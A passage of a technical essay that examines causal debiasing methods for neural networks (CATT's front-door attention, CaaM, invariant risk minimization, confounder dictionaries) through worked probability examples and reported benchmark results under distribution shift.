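Yang and colleagues first draw the input, mediator and output in a row, with a double-headed arrow between input and output to represent hidden confounding. A more detailed drawing expands that arrow for the caption "person riding horse". The confounder C is the common-sense knowledge that people ride horses. It points to the image X, and also to the detected objects M because that knowledge determines which objects the detector can name. The objects then lead to the sentence Y.

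This graph contains the back-door path X ← C → M, so the mediator M is confounded. A footnote shortens the path X ← C → M → Y to X ↔ Y for convenience, which hides the arrow from C to M. The paper's supplement uses another graph, in which C points only to X and Y. That graph meets all three conditions and the derivation is correct for it, but the supplement doesn't explain why it omits the arrow from C to M.

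Even if the detected objects and the content that attention selects are different variables, C still affects the selected content through the objects when attention selects from them. If the objects also affect the sentence directly, the selected content doesn't carry all of their effect, which violates full mediation.

### A case where the formula works

As an example, suppose C, X, M and Y can each be 0 or 1, and C is a fair coin toss that nobody records. X equals 1 with probability 0.8 if C = 1 and 0.2 if C = 0. M equals 1 with probability 0.9 if X = 1 and 0.1 if X = 0. Y equals 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.3M + 0.4C.

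In the data, Y equals 1 in 69% of cases with X = 1 and 21% of cases with X = 0, a difference of 0.48. Setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability that M = 1 by 0.8, and M raises the probability that Y = 1 by 0.3, so the true effect of X on Y is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The other half of the observed difference comes from C.

The front-door formula recovers 0.24 without using C. Its inner sum needs the probability that Y = 1 for each combination of m and x′, all of which can be read from the data:

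| | x′ = 1 | x′ = 0 | Average over x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| M = 0 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The two values of X are equally common, so each column gets a weight of 0.5. For X = 1, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.57. For X = 0, it gives 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.33. The difference is 0.24, as it should be.

### Averaging over inputs like the current one

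The correction depends on using the same weights for x′ whatever the current input is. If all the weight instead goes to inputs with the same value of X as the current one, the result for X = 1 uses only the first column, 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.69, and the result for X = 0 uses only the second, 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.21. The difference is still 0.48, as it was before the adjustment. If matching inputs receive a share w of the weight, the difference is 0.48w, so a share of 0.75 gives 0.36.

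CATT's cross-sample attention can drift this way because its weights depend on the current input. Sharing the learned matrices between the two attention layers could make the problem worse. If those matrices give a person's query a high score against a horse in the same image, they will also give it a high score against horse-like dictionary entries. The average that was supposed to pair the person with bikes and mirrors could then consist mostly of horses. How far this happens depends on what the network learns, and measuring which entries receive the weight would show it.

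Some prompting methods for language models set w = 1 in their formulas. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a short written chain of reasoning R as the mediator between a question Q and an answer A. It treats the question as a constant and drops the sum over other questions. This leaves Σᵣ P(r | Q) P(A | r, Q), which equals P(A | Q) by the ordinary rules of probability, and P(A | Q) is the quantity the method was meant to correct. The method also adds worked examples to the prompt, so it can still give better answers than the model alone, but the simplified formula does not explain why.

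Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, make the same simplification for questions that come with external documents E. They note that the standard criterion fails because the documents influence both the question and the reasoning, so they condition on E. But without the sum over questions, their formula reduces to Σₑ P(A | Q, e) P(e), which is a back-door adjustment for the documents and does not correct the hidden bias inside the model.

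### A confounder that reaches the mediator

Suppose C also affects the mediator, as in Yang and colleagues' detailed diagram, with P(M = 1) = 0.1 + 0.5X + 0.3C and everything else unchanged. Changing X from 0 to 1 raises the probability that M = 1 by 0.5, so the true effect is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The observed difference is 0.44, and the front-door formula gives about 0.30, or roughly twice the true effect.

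The formula overestimates the effect of X on M as 0.68 instead of 0.50, because C makes X and M rise together. It also overestimates the effect of M on Y as 0.44 instead of 0.30, because comparing cases with the same X no longer removes the link between M and C.

The formula removes about half of the bias in this example, but it isn't guaranteed to err in the same direction in other cases. If C instead lowers the mediator, with P(M = 1) = 0.4 + 0.5X − 0.3C, the true effect is still 0.15, but the formula underestimates it at about 0.07.

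The detailed drawing has another problem if taken literally, because it has no direct arrow from C to Y. The output then depends only on the mediator, so P(Y | m, x′) is the same for every x′, averaging over other inputs has no effect, and the formula reduces to P(Y | X). For example, with P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.3M and the first confounded mediator, the formula gives the observed difference of 0.20, while the true effect is 0.15. All the confounding in this graph is between the image and the mediator, a stage that cross-sample attention does not change.

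Guo and colleagues study the general case, in which a hidden cause affects the input, the mediator and the output. The effect is then generally not identifiable, meaning that different causal models can produce the same data but imply different effects, so more data of the same kind can't solve the problem.

They show that two recorded proxies for the hidden cause can make the effect identifiable, if the proxies carry enough information about the cause and meet certain independence conditions. In one of their schemes, one proxy may be related to the input and the other to the output. Part of the requirement can't be tested and has to rest on knowledge of the subject. CATT doesn't use such proxies.

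### Features computed from the image

Li et al.'s CICF paper answers the worry about a confounded mediator. CICF's early layers are a fixed function after training, so the confounder can influence the features only through the image, and no back-door path connects the image and the features. The same argument could help CATT. Its training data shaped the detector and the attention weights, but these stay the same across images, so they don't act as a varying common cause.

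*An Introduction to Causal Discovery* notes that front-door adjustment also requires common support, meaning that the data must contain both treated and untreated cases at every value of the mediator. In the smoking example, there must be both smokers and non-smokers at each level of tar. Wu and Robeva likewise assume that every combination of values has a positive probability. The formula relies on variation in the mediator that the input doesn't determine, and features computed from an image by a fixed function have no such variation.

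Li and colleagues check only that an image paired with its own features has positive probability. The formula also requires P(Y | m, x′) when m comes from one image and x′ is another, and such a pair occurs in the data only if the two images have identical features.

If M always equals X in the binary example and P(Y = 1) is still 0.1 + 0.3M + 0.4C, then Y equals 1 in 72% of cases with X = 1 and 18% of cases with X = 0, and the true effect of X is 0.3. But if P(Y = 1) were 0.9C, the data would show the same percentages, and the effect of X would be zero. These two situations can't be distinguished using records of X, M and Y alone. A neural network will still produce an answer for a pair of X and M values it has never seen, but that answer comes from its architecture and training procedure, not from evidence about the pair.

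### Does the image cause the label?

Even a perfect estimate of P(Y | do(X)) is useful only if a classifier should predict that quantity, which depends on how the labels arise. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, where the model predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, where it predicts a cause from its effect.

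Their example of anticausal prediction is recognising handwritten digits. Someone intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image. Editing the pixels afterwards would not change what the person meant to write. P(Y | do(X)) is therefore P(Y), the overall frequency of each digit, and a classifier that predicted it would give the same answer for every image. To recognise the digit, the model has to use the correlation between image and intention.

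Distribution shift also affects the two situations differently. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns causes into effects does not change when the causes become more or less common. In causal prediction, P(Y | X) therefore stays the same if the mix of inputs changes. In anticausal prediction, P(X | Y) stays the same if the mix of labels changes, but P(Y | X) can change. Suppose a stroke appears in 90% of 7s and 10% of 1s. If the two digits are equally common, an image with the stroke is a 7 with probability 0.9. If only one digit in ten is a 7, the probability falls to 0.5, even though people still write both digits the same way.

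*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that many classifiers seem to solve anticausal problems, but Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, treat the pixels as the cause of what a human annotator writes. This seems right for the captions and answers in the CATT experiments, since people wrote them while looking at the pictures. It would be wrong for a chest X-ray labelled with a laboratory test result, because the disease causes both the shadow on the image and the test result.

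However, if annotators use only the image, the complete image has no confounder with the label, and P(Y | X) already equals P(Y | do(X)). The ground may be correlated with wings in the picture, but an annotator who sees the whole picture still writes "bird" because of the bird. A model can still fail under shift because, as Schölkopf and colleagues mention, learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well where training inputs are common and badly elsewhere. The rule "birds stand on the ground" is one such function. On this account, the problem is which function the network learns, and replacing P(Y | X) with P(Y | do(X)) does not address it.

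Which remedy to use also depends on how the labels arise. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) studies predictors whose output should not change when an irrelevant attribute, such as the background, changes. If the input causes the label and the attribute is confounded with it, the predictions should be independent of the attribute overall. If the label causes the input, or the correlation comes from how people selected the data, the predictions should be independent of the attribute within each class. Enforcing the wrong condition may leave the dependence in place or discard useful information. A module that works the same way for every dataset cannot account for this difference.

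### Carrying a causal effect to new data

In *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) give the most direct argument that P(Y | do(X)) helps under distribution shift. A quantity is transportable if an estimate from one domain remains valid in another. In their model, hidden concepts such as "flippers" and "wing" influence both the image and the label an annotator gives it, while nuisance factors such as the background influence only the image. They assume that the frequency of the concepts and the labelling process stay the same across domains, but that the nuisance factors and the way they combine with concepts to form an image may change.

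They prove three things under these assumptions. P(Y | X) differs between the two domains because it includes the correlations specific to each. P(Y | do(X)) is the same in both because setting the image from outside removes every influence on it, including any that differ between the domains. But P(Y | do(X)) is not identifiable from images and labels alone, so a model cannot simply learn this stable quantity from its training set.

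The assumption about concepts matters a great deal. The table returns to the first version of the binary example and shows how the probability that Y = 1 changes under two kinds of shift:

| Data | If X = 1 | If X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Link between C and X reversed | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C = 1 in 90% of cases | 0.76 | 0.41 |

The interventional probabilities from the training data are 0.57 and 0.33. When the link between C and X reverses, they are off by 0.12, while the ordinary training probabilities are off by 0.24. Mao and colleagues allow this kind of shift. The causal estimate is better in this case, though still not the best possible prediction.

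When C itself becomes more common, the interventional probabilities change too, to 0.73 and 0.49. The old interventional probabilities then have about twice the average squared error of the ordinary training probabilities. Yang and colleagues motivate CATT with a shift of this second kind. In their example, the knowledge that people ride horses dominates the training data, while the knowledge that people drive carriages dominates the test data. A front-door average over the training set still reflects the old mix of knowledge, so even a correct estimate might not transfer to the test data.

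To make the effect identifiable, Mao and colleagues add assumptions about the image and the network. They divide the image into causal factors, such as the shape of a waterbird, and spurious factors, such as patches of blue. They then assume that the network can take the causal factors from a representation r of the current image and the spurious factors from another image x′. This leads to

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σᵣ P(r | x) Σₓ′ P(Y | r, x′) P(x′)

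This looks just like the front-door formula, but Mao and colleagues note that r is not exactly a mediator, and their proof instead uses a back-door adjustment in which x′ supplies the spurious factors. They also acknowledge that their division of the image may not hold in every setting.

The network follows the formula more closely than CATT does. One branch receives a representation of the current image, and another receives small patches, which preserve colour and texture but lose the overall shape. During training, the patches come from an image of the same class. At test time, they come from randomly chosen training images of any class, and the network averages the resulting predictions. If the patch branch has learned to associate water with waterbirds, this averaging should largely cancel the association.

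They tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs waterbirds mostly with water in training and breaks this link in the test:

| Method | In-distribution test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3% | 52.0% |
| New network, single prediction | 96.8% | 71.6% |
| New network, averaged predictions | 96.8% | 77.9% |

The shifted score is for the group of images on which the model does worst. Averaging added 6.3 points, but the network design had already added 19.6. On handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, averaging raised shifted accuracy from 38.8% to 51.4% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 97.4% to 82.9%. One would expect this kind of loss when a method stops using a correlation that still holds in the test data.

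### Contexts that the training set lacks

All these averages use P(x′) from the training set. They can change how much weight the model gives to familiar contexts, but they give zero weight to a context that never appears in training. For example, if every animal in the training images stands on ground or in water, neither the full set of images nor a dictionary made from it contains snow.

As with the fish in the sky in back-door adjustment, the training data provide no estimate of a term the formula needs, here P(Y | m, x′) with a snowy x′. A designer could add snowy pictures to the dictionary, but without labelled examples the network would still have no data from which to learn how snow should affect its prediction. The prediction will be correct if the network has learned to ignore backgrounds in general, but the method was supposed to produce that ability.

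The example of reversed correlations is easier than a test with entirely new contexts, which requires the model to extrapolate. In the example, every combination of values already occurs in training and only the frequencies change. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang argue that a study of robustness must specify what the model is robust against, but the front-door derivation of CATT doesn't specify a particular shift.

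### The formula as a regularizer

CATT might still reduce bias even if it does not identify the causal effect. Cross-sample attention could act as a regularizer, which is anything in training that steers a model towards some solutions over others, usually to improve its results on new data. It mixes features from other samples into the prediction, which may make the model rely less on shortcuts such as the snowboard.

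Once CATT's dictionary is fixed, both attention outputs depend only on the current input, so the final prediction does too. The standard classification loss is lowest when that prediction equals P(Y | X) in the training data. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data would therefore learn the ordinary correlation, with or without the second attention layer. Any reduction in bias has to come from how that layer affects a network with limited capacity and training data.

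The experiments with CICF offer some support for this defence. Besides testing on different artistic styles, Li and colleagues used four collections of digits (handwritten digits, a colourful variant of them, house numbers and synthetic images), training on three and testing on the fourth, with each collection serving as the test set in turn. With stronger augmentation, CICF raised average accuracy from 79.7% to 81.7%, while MAML, the meta-learning method it resembles, raised it to 80.3%. With simple augmentation, both methods raised it from 73.7% to 76.5%. MAML's training rule was not derived from the front-door argument, so its equal score with simple augmentation suggests that the trial training step can help whether or not the causal account is correct. On VLCS, which combines four photo collections, CICF raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.7% with stronger augmentation, while MAML lowered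 it to 72.6%.

These results offer less support for CATT, which concatenates features and has no trial step. Li and colleagues' warning that a network can learn to ignore the added features applies to it directly. Because the front-door formula no longer provides a reason to expect the gains to carry over, a regularizer also has to be tested separately on each kind of shift, against controls with the same capacity and ordinary alternatives such as augmentation.

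## How can a model separate an object from its context without context labels?

CATT's front-door derivation does not require identifying the confounder. CaaM, a module by Wang and colleagues, is meant to discover the confounder by sorting training images into groups and favouring features that predict the label equally well in every group.

Earlier methods relied on context labels to group images. If every image in a group shows water, the water can't help a classifier distinguish a duck from a bear within that group, so the classifier has to use the animal. Wang and colleagues call each group a split and treat it as one value of the confounder in the back-door formula.

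### Over-adjustment

Like any back-door adjustment, grouping images by context label requires examples of each class in every context. If the sky split contains no fish, its classifier will differ from those for other splits whether or not the background is misleading. Wang and colleagues tested context-based methods on NICO, a collection of photographs with context labels. Accuracy was fairly stable with two to four splits but dropped sharply when every context had its own split.

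The usual remedy is to merge contexts until each split contains every class, for example sky with grass and water with ground. But the splits can then differ in more than scenery. Birds photographed in the sky have open wings, while birds on water or ground mostly have folded ones, so a method that removes whatever varies between the splits will also discard wing features. Wang and colleagues call this over-adjustment.

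For example, suppose each split contains 50 birds and 50 other animals, none of which have wings. All 50 birds in the sky-and-grass split have open wings, but only five in the other split do. None of the animals without open wings are birds in the first split, but 45 of 95 (47%) are in the second. No single rule based on open wings is best in both splits, so a method that requires a stable rule will discard that feature.

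Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to a dependence between the mediator (the wing) and the context. Their algebra doesn't quite establish this, because the expression they call a false estimate sums to the ordinary back-door formula. Pearl's condition that the adjustment variable must contain no effect of X, the image, explains the problem more clearly. In their graph, the wing lies on the path from the image to the label, so a split that partly records wing position breaks this condition.

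CaaM addresses this by partitioning the data in many different ways. A later partition may have birds with open wings in every split, so the wings no longer vary with the splits and the model can use them.

### Two opposite attention maps

To compute its object and context maps, the version of CaaM for convolutional networks starts with CBAM, a standard attention module that calculates a score z for each part of the image features x. The sigmoid function turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1:

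object features c = sigmoid(z) × x

context features s = sigmoid(−z) × x

The two weights always add up to one, so a part with a weight of 0.9 in the object map has a weight of 0.1 in the context map.

The vision transformer version gets the object features from ordinary attention and the context features from the same formula with negative scores:

s = softmax(−QKᵀ / √d) V

In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the context weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which are the object weights in reverse order. The middle token has the same weight in both maps, so they are not exact complements. The context map gives the most weight to the tokens that match the query worst, and these are not necessarily the background.

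Neither formula determines which map will cover the object. The layers also mix the two streams. In the transformer, each layer adds the previous layer's combined output to its object features, and that output includes context features. Any separation therefore has to come from training.

Wang and colleagues normally put CaaM in the last two blocks of ResNet18 or the last four layers of T2T-ViT7, a small vision transformer. This adds few parameters but raises the computation per image by about a quarter.

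### Three classifiers and an invariance penalty

CaaM trains three linear classifiers to predict the same label. The first receives the sum of the object and context features, which encourages the two maps together to retain everything that helps prediction. The second receives only the context features and learns to use whatever in them helps predict the label. The third receives only the object features and has to predict the label well in every split. After training, CaaM uses only the third classifier.

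The requirement to work in every split comes from invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method from 2019 for data from several known sources, or environments. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Checking this directly would mean refitting the classifier in each environment again and again, so the practical version uses a cheaper test. It multiplies the classifier's scores by a number w and measures how the loss Lₜ in each split t would change if w moved slightly away from 1:

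penalty = Σₜ (dLₜ/dw at w = 1)²

Suppose a classifier gives images with ground an 80% chance of showing a bird and images without ground a 20% chance. This rule is right for 90% of images in one split and 70% in another, so its 80% confidence is too low for the first split and too high for the second. The derivatives are about −0.14 and 0.14, so the penalty is about 0.04. The penalty would be zero for a wing-based rule that was right for 80% of images in both splits.

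Wang and colleagues use this form of the penalty only when they divide the images into new splits. To train the object features, they fit a separate classifier in each split and penalise differences between the classifiers' weights. They use the average of these weights as the final object classifier.

### How CaaM finds its own splits

Training alternates between the network and the partition:

1. An ordinary model learns to predict the labels. CaaM assumes that this model has picked up some of the context bias and uses it to create the first partition.
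2. With the partition fixed, the network learns the two attention maps and the classifiers.
3. With the network fixed, CaaM moves images between splits to make the context classifier's loss, including its invariance penalty, as large as possible.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for a total of 5 to 20 rounds.

In step 3, every training image has an adjustable probability of belonging to each split. If the context classifier relies on ground to recognise birds, the penalty is high when ground predicts birds well in one split and badly in another. In the next round, ground is no longer a stable cue, so the object classifier has to recognise birds without it.

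Invariance is a different and often stricter requirement than back-door adjustment, although Wang and colleagues describe training across splits as equivalent to adjustment. In the earlier back-door example, adjustment preserved the effect of the wing-like shape, but a strict invariance rule would reject the shape because the probability of a bird given the shape depended on the context. CaaM also differs from back-door adjustment by giving all splits equal weight, however common they are.

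### What CaaM achieved in 2021

The main shifted test used ten animal classes from NICO, with ten contexts for each class. Seven of each class's contexts appeared in training, with the share of images kept ranging from 100% for the most common context to 2% for the rarest. The other three appeared only in the test, so a model had to recognise dogs on snow, for example, without having seen any in training. The most common context differed between classes as far as possible, so dogs were mostly on grass and cats mostly on snow.

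Some contexts in the NICO dataset are properties of the animal rather than its background, such as its colour or what it is doing ("eating", "lying"). White bears, for example, appear only in the test set, and an attention map that separates the animal from its surroundings can't separate a bear from its colour.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad object classes. They tested these models on held-out ImageNet-9 images and on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real photographs that standard classifiers had misclassified, often because of misleading colours, textures or backgrounds.

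| Model | NICO (shifted) | ImageNet-9 (in-distribution) | ImageNet-A (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 42.61% | 95.00% | 33.67% |
| ResNet18 with CBAM | 42.46% | 94.81% | 34.31% |
| ResNet18 with Mixup | 41.46% | 95.43% | 37.71% |
| ResNet18 with IRM, given splits | 41.46% | 94.13% | 33.52% |
| ResNet18 with CaaM, given splits | 45.77% | 95.52% | 35.60% |
| ResNet18 with CaaM, learned splits | 46.62% | 96.19% | 38.55% |
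| T2T-ViT7 | 35.62% | 88.76% | 31.28% |
| T2T-ViT7 with Mixup | 34.31% | 89.72% | 30.73% |
| T2T-ViT7 with CaaM, given splits | 37.54% | 90.05% | 32.01% |
| T2T-ViT7 with CaaM, learned splits | 37.61% | 90.33% | 32.38% |

With learned splits, CaaM improved both networks on both shifted tests, but the gains were smaller for the transformer. On ImageNet-A, it raised ResNet18's accuracy by 4.88 points. Mixup, a simpler method that trains on blends of two images and their labels, raised it by 4.04 points. Mixup did not help on NICO, where ReBias, a debiasing method, came closest to CaaM, scoring 45.23% with ResNet18.

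Wang and colleagues report a single score for each method and no measure of variation across runs, so readers can't tell whether the smaller differences would hold with a different random seed. The 0.07-point difference between given and learned splits for the transformer on NICO is almost certainly too small to matter.

CaaM also improved both networks on the in-distribution test, so, as with CATT, part of the benefit probably comes from something else, such as better features or stronger regularization. The results only partly support the motivation for CaaM, which was that ordinary attention helps in distribution and hurts under shift. CBAM slightly lowered accuracy on NICO, as expected, but it also lowered in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet-9 and raised accuracy on ImageNet-A.

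### How much do the learned splits contribute?

CaaM did better with learned splits than with given ones, but the given ones were crude. For NICO, Wang and colleagues sorted the images by context and cut the list into equal parts. For ImageNet-9, which has no context labels, they clustered images by texture. Even with the given splits, CaaM achieved 3.16 points of its 4.01-point gain on NICO with ResNet18, and 1.92 points of its 1.99-point gain with the transformer. The learned splits mattered more on ImageNet-A, where they added 2.95 points for ResNet18.

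Two further experiments on NICO changed the alternating procedure:

| Version | ResNet18 | T2T-ViT7 |
|---|---|---|
| No CaaM | 42.61% | 35.62% |
| Random splits in each round | 43.38% | 36.15% |
| Network reset in each round | 44.46% | 35.46% |
| Full CaaM | 46.62% | 37.61% |

Assigning images to splits at random removed most of the gain for both networks, so CaaM's method of assigning them appears to matter. Resetting the network's weights in every round also hurt performance, which suggests that the model benefits from building on what it learned under earlier partitions. The number of splits made less difference. With given splits, ResNet18 scored 44.92% with two splits, 45.77% with four and 45.74% with eight.

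CaaM helped more in rare contexts than in frequent ones. Wang and colleagues report that it improved on CBAM by 13.37% in each class's seven rarest contexts, including the three unseen ones, and by 9.64% in the three most frequent. These are presumably relative improvements, because the overall gain over CBAM was only 4.16 percentage points. A method that reduces reliance on context should help more in rare contexts, though the gain in frequent contexts again suggests a more general benefit.

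CaaM's attention maps usually covered the animal better than the baselines' maps did, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge failures on images with several objects. CaaM did not attend accurately to both bears in an image of two, or to a horse with people nearby. A nearby person is neither the object nor scenery, and Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting for surrounding objects in future work.

### The same data can have different confounders

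The most serious objection to CaaM is that the images and labels may not contain enough information to identify the context. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that learning stable features from pooled data is impossible in general without further assumptions or information. Its example has two binary features, X₁ and X₂, and data from two environments of equal size.

In one scenario, X₁ is the stable feature and matches the label in 75% of cases in both environments. X₂ is spurious and matches it in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. In the alternative scenario, X₂ is stable and matches the label in 85% of cases everywhere, while X₁ matches it in 80% and 70%. Once the environments are pooled, both scenarios produce the same data:

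| Features that match the label | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only X₁ | 11.25% |
| Only X₂ | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

An algorithm given only these data must give the same answer in both scenarios, so it will be wrong in at least one. More data of the same kind won't help. With environment labels, the algorithm can identify the unstable feature as the one whose match rate changes between environments.

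Lin and colleagues confirmed this with coloured images of handwritten digits. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other. The table gives accuracy after a shift in the spurious feature. EIIL, like CaaM, infers its own splits.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
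| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL trains an ordinary model, assumes that it has learned the spurious feature, and looks for splits of the training data in which that model's predictions are unstable. This works when colour is the stronger but less reliable cue, but if colour is also the more reliable cue, EIIL discards the right feature.

CaaM creates its first partition in much the same way, so it depends on a similar assumption. Its splits can expose the background if ordinary training picks that up first, but CaaM could treat the animal as the bias if training picks up the animal first.

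Giving each image its own split probabilities can also make a stable feature seem completely unstable. Suppose the feature matches the label in 75% of cases. A free assignment could put all the matching cases in one split and all the others in a second, so the feature would match the label in 100% of cases in one split and 0% in the other. Lin and colleagues prove that assigning individual samples freely violates a condition their method needs to identify stable features, and they list EIIL as an example of a method that does this.

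Their proof doesn't transfer directly to CaaM, which chooses later partitions using only the context features. This partly protects the object features, if the two maps have already separated correctly. Wang and colleagues also argue that their training converges because causal features are stable under any partition. Features that determine the label completely would be stable, since no regrouping could make them fail, but a partial cue such as open wings is not, as over-adjustment shows.

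Extra information about the images can help when there is no full set of environment labels. *ZIN* groups images using data such as the time or place of a photograph. These data must separate the conditions under which the spurious feature behaves differently, but add nothing about the label beyond what the stable features provide. One test involved recognising smiling in celebrity photographs where smiling was spuriously linked to gender. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with ordinary training, 50.5% with EIIL, and 67.3% with ZIN using seven other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%.

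Inferred splits sometimes work. Lin and colleagues trained models to classify land cover from satellite data and tested them on Africa, which was absent from the training data. EIIL raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.8%, and their own method, which used location, reached 66.1%. CaaM can therefore succeed on NICO without contradicting the theorem, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the same success on a dataset with a different kind of bias.

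### Can the invariance penalty fail with correct splits?

IRM can fail even when the environment labels are correct. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study data with stable features and environmental features, whose link to the label varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of environmental features. With fewer environments, its solution relies partly on the environmental features. CaaM may have the same problem, because it normally uses four splits at a time and photographic backgrounds vary in far more than four ways. However, the simplified data in the study do not closely model photographs.

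For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can almost satisfy the IRM penalty and closely match the ideal predictor on the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model once the test environment is different enough. If the spurious correlation reverses there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. They extend these results to several related penalties, so replacing the IRM penalty with a similar one doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

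The test with the multiplier w, used in the practical form of IRM, causes a separate failure. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* A reliable feature is wrong in 10% of cases in every environment, while a spurious feature is wrong in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The true IRM solution uses only the reliable feature and has a squared-error loss of 0.18 in the test environment, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical form of IRM.

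The practical form fails because it only checks whether scaling all the scores up or down by a single multiplier would help. A predictor can use both features and still pass this check in both training environments. In this example, all three predictors make the same yes-or-no decisions, so the failure affects their confidence but not their accuracy. CaaM's object classifier avoids this weakness by comparing full classifiers across splits, but the step that creates the splits still uses the multiplier.

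The environments also have to differ in how spurious features relate to the label. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show for a linear model that if this relation is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable features. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. Zhou and colleagues also show that even when the data are sufficient to identify the stable features, finding them can be too hard for any efficient algorithm, assuming that a related search problem is hard.

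Their experiments suggest that the penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to invariance. On coloured digits with no difference in bias between the training environments, IRM still reached 61% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 54% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 68% to 74% when the bias was strong, but only from 84% to 86% when the shared bias was absent. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of one to three points.

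### New evidence from text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, November 2026) is more favourable to IRM. It tested the method on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, with three kinds of shortcut created in each dataset: words that depended on the label, words that shared a hidden cause with the label, and correlations that came from selecting certain examples. Each shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other and reversed in the test data.

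IRM beat ordinary training on the reversed test in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. It scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training on the in-distribution test, as expected, because it discards a useful but unstable cue. Unlike CaaM's results, these are averages over three runs with standard deviations.

This success depended on environments that Grunenwald and colleagues had built to expose the shortcut. When they made the two environments identical, IRM could no longer detect any instability and behaved like ordinary training. They also trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, DistilBERT, so the results may not carry over to training a whole network. They note that earlier studies found little benefit when natural differences, such as genre, defined the environments.

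Grunenwald and colleagues' results for hidden common causes conflict with their main results. They chose the strength of IRM's penalty by its accuracy on shifted data, and they write that every version of IRM beat ordinary training in this search. But their table shows ordinary training ahead in all twelve comparisons that involved a hidden common cause. Causal attention is meant to remove the bias that hidden common causes create, and the conflict makes it hard to say how reliable IRM's gain is.

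Two tests used more realistic shortcuts. In one, the model had to identify people's professions from short biographies. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the test data reversed the link. IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% across ten pairs of professions.

The other test inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with misleading names from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unmodified reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty raised overall accuracy on the shifted test only from 73.9% to 74.5%. The names already carried meaning for the language model, so suppressing them apparently also removed useful information about sentiment.

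David Lopez-Paz, who co-introduced IRM, still defends the search for invariant features. But in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), he cites studies from 2021 and concedes that the evidence for IRM's advantage over ordinary training "was limited". He also describes the lack of a "golden recipe" for choosing environments as a central obstacle to generalising beyond the training distribution.

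## How do confounder dictionaries work, and does their content matter?

CaaM sorts the training images into groups, while a confounder dictionary lets a single network take all the confounder's values into account at once. Most dictionary designs follow the same steps:

1. Choose a confounder, such as the scene around a person, and use a pretrained network to extract a feature vector for it from each training image.
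2. Group these vectors by class label or by clustering, and store the average of each group as a dictionary entry zᵢ. The group's share of the training data gives its probability P(zᵢ).
3. Compare the features x of the current input with every entry to get attention weights λᵢ.
4. Add the weighted sum of the entries to the input's own features, and predict the label from the result.

With learned matrices W₁ and W₂, the prediction is

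P(Y | do(X)) ≈ softmax(W₁x + W₂ Σᵢ λᵢ P(zᵢ) zᵢ)

The justification is the back-door formula, with the same geometric-mean approximation as in CATT, but the attention weights λᵢ appear in neither.

### The formula with and without attention

Without λᵢ, the weighted sum is the same vector for every input. Multiplying it by W₂ gives one fixed number per label, like the bias terms in an ordinary classifier, so the dictionary has no effect on how the prediction depends on x.

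In the earlier example of the wing-like shape, back-door adjustment changed the probability of a bird from 0.78 to 0.60 with the shape and from 0.22 to 0.40 without it. A classifier that also received each image's actual context would learn that the shape adds 1.35 to the log-odds of a bird and that ground adds 3.04 compared with water. Averaging the context term afterwards would give 0.66 and 0.34, fairly close to the exact adjustment. A classifier that receives the same average vector with every training image can't learn what ground contributes, so it still gives 0.78 and 0.22.

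Attention makes the added vector vary with the input. But if the model gives most of the attention for an image of a bird on the ground to the ground entries, the weights resemble P(z | X), the weights the adjustment was supposed to replace. Neither version computes the back-door sum, so the evidence for these dictionaries has to come from experiments.

### Dictionaries of objects and words

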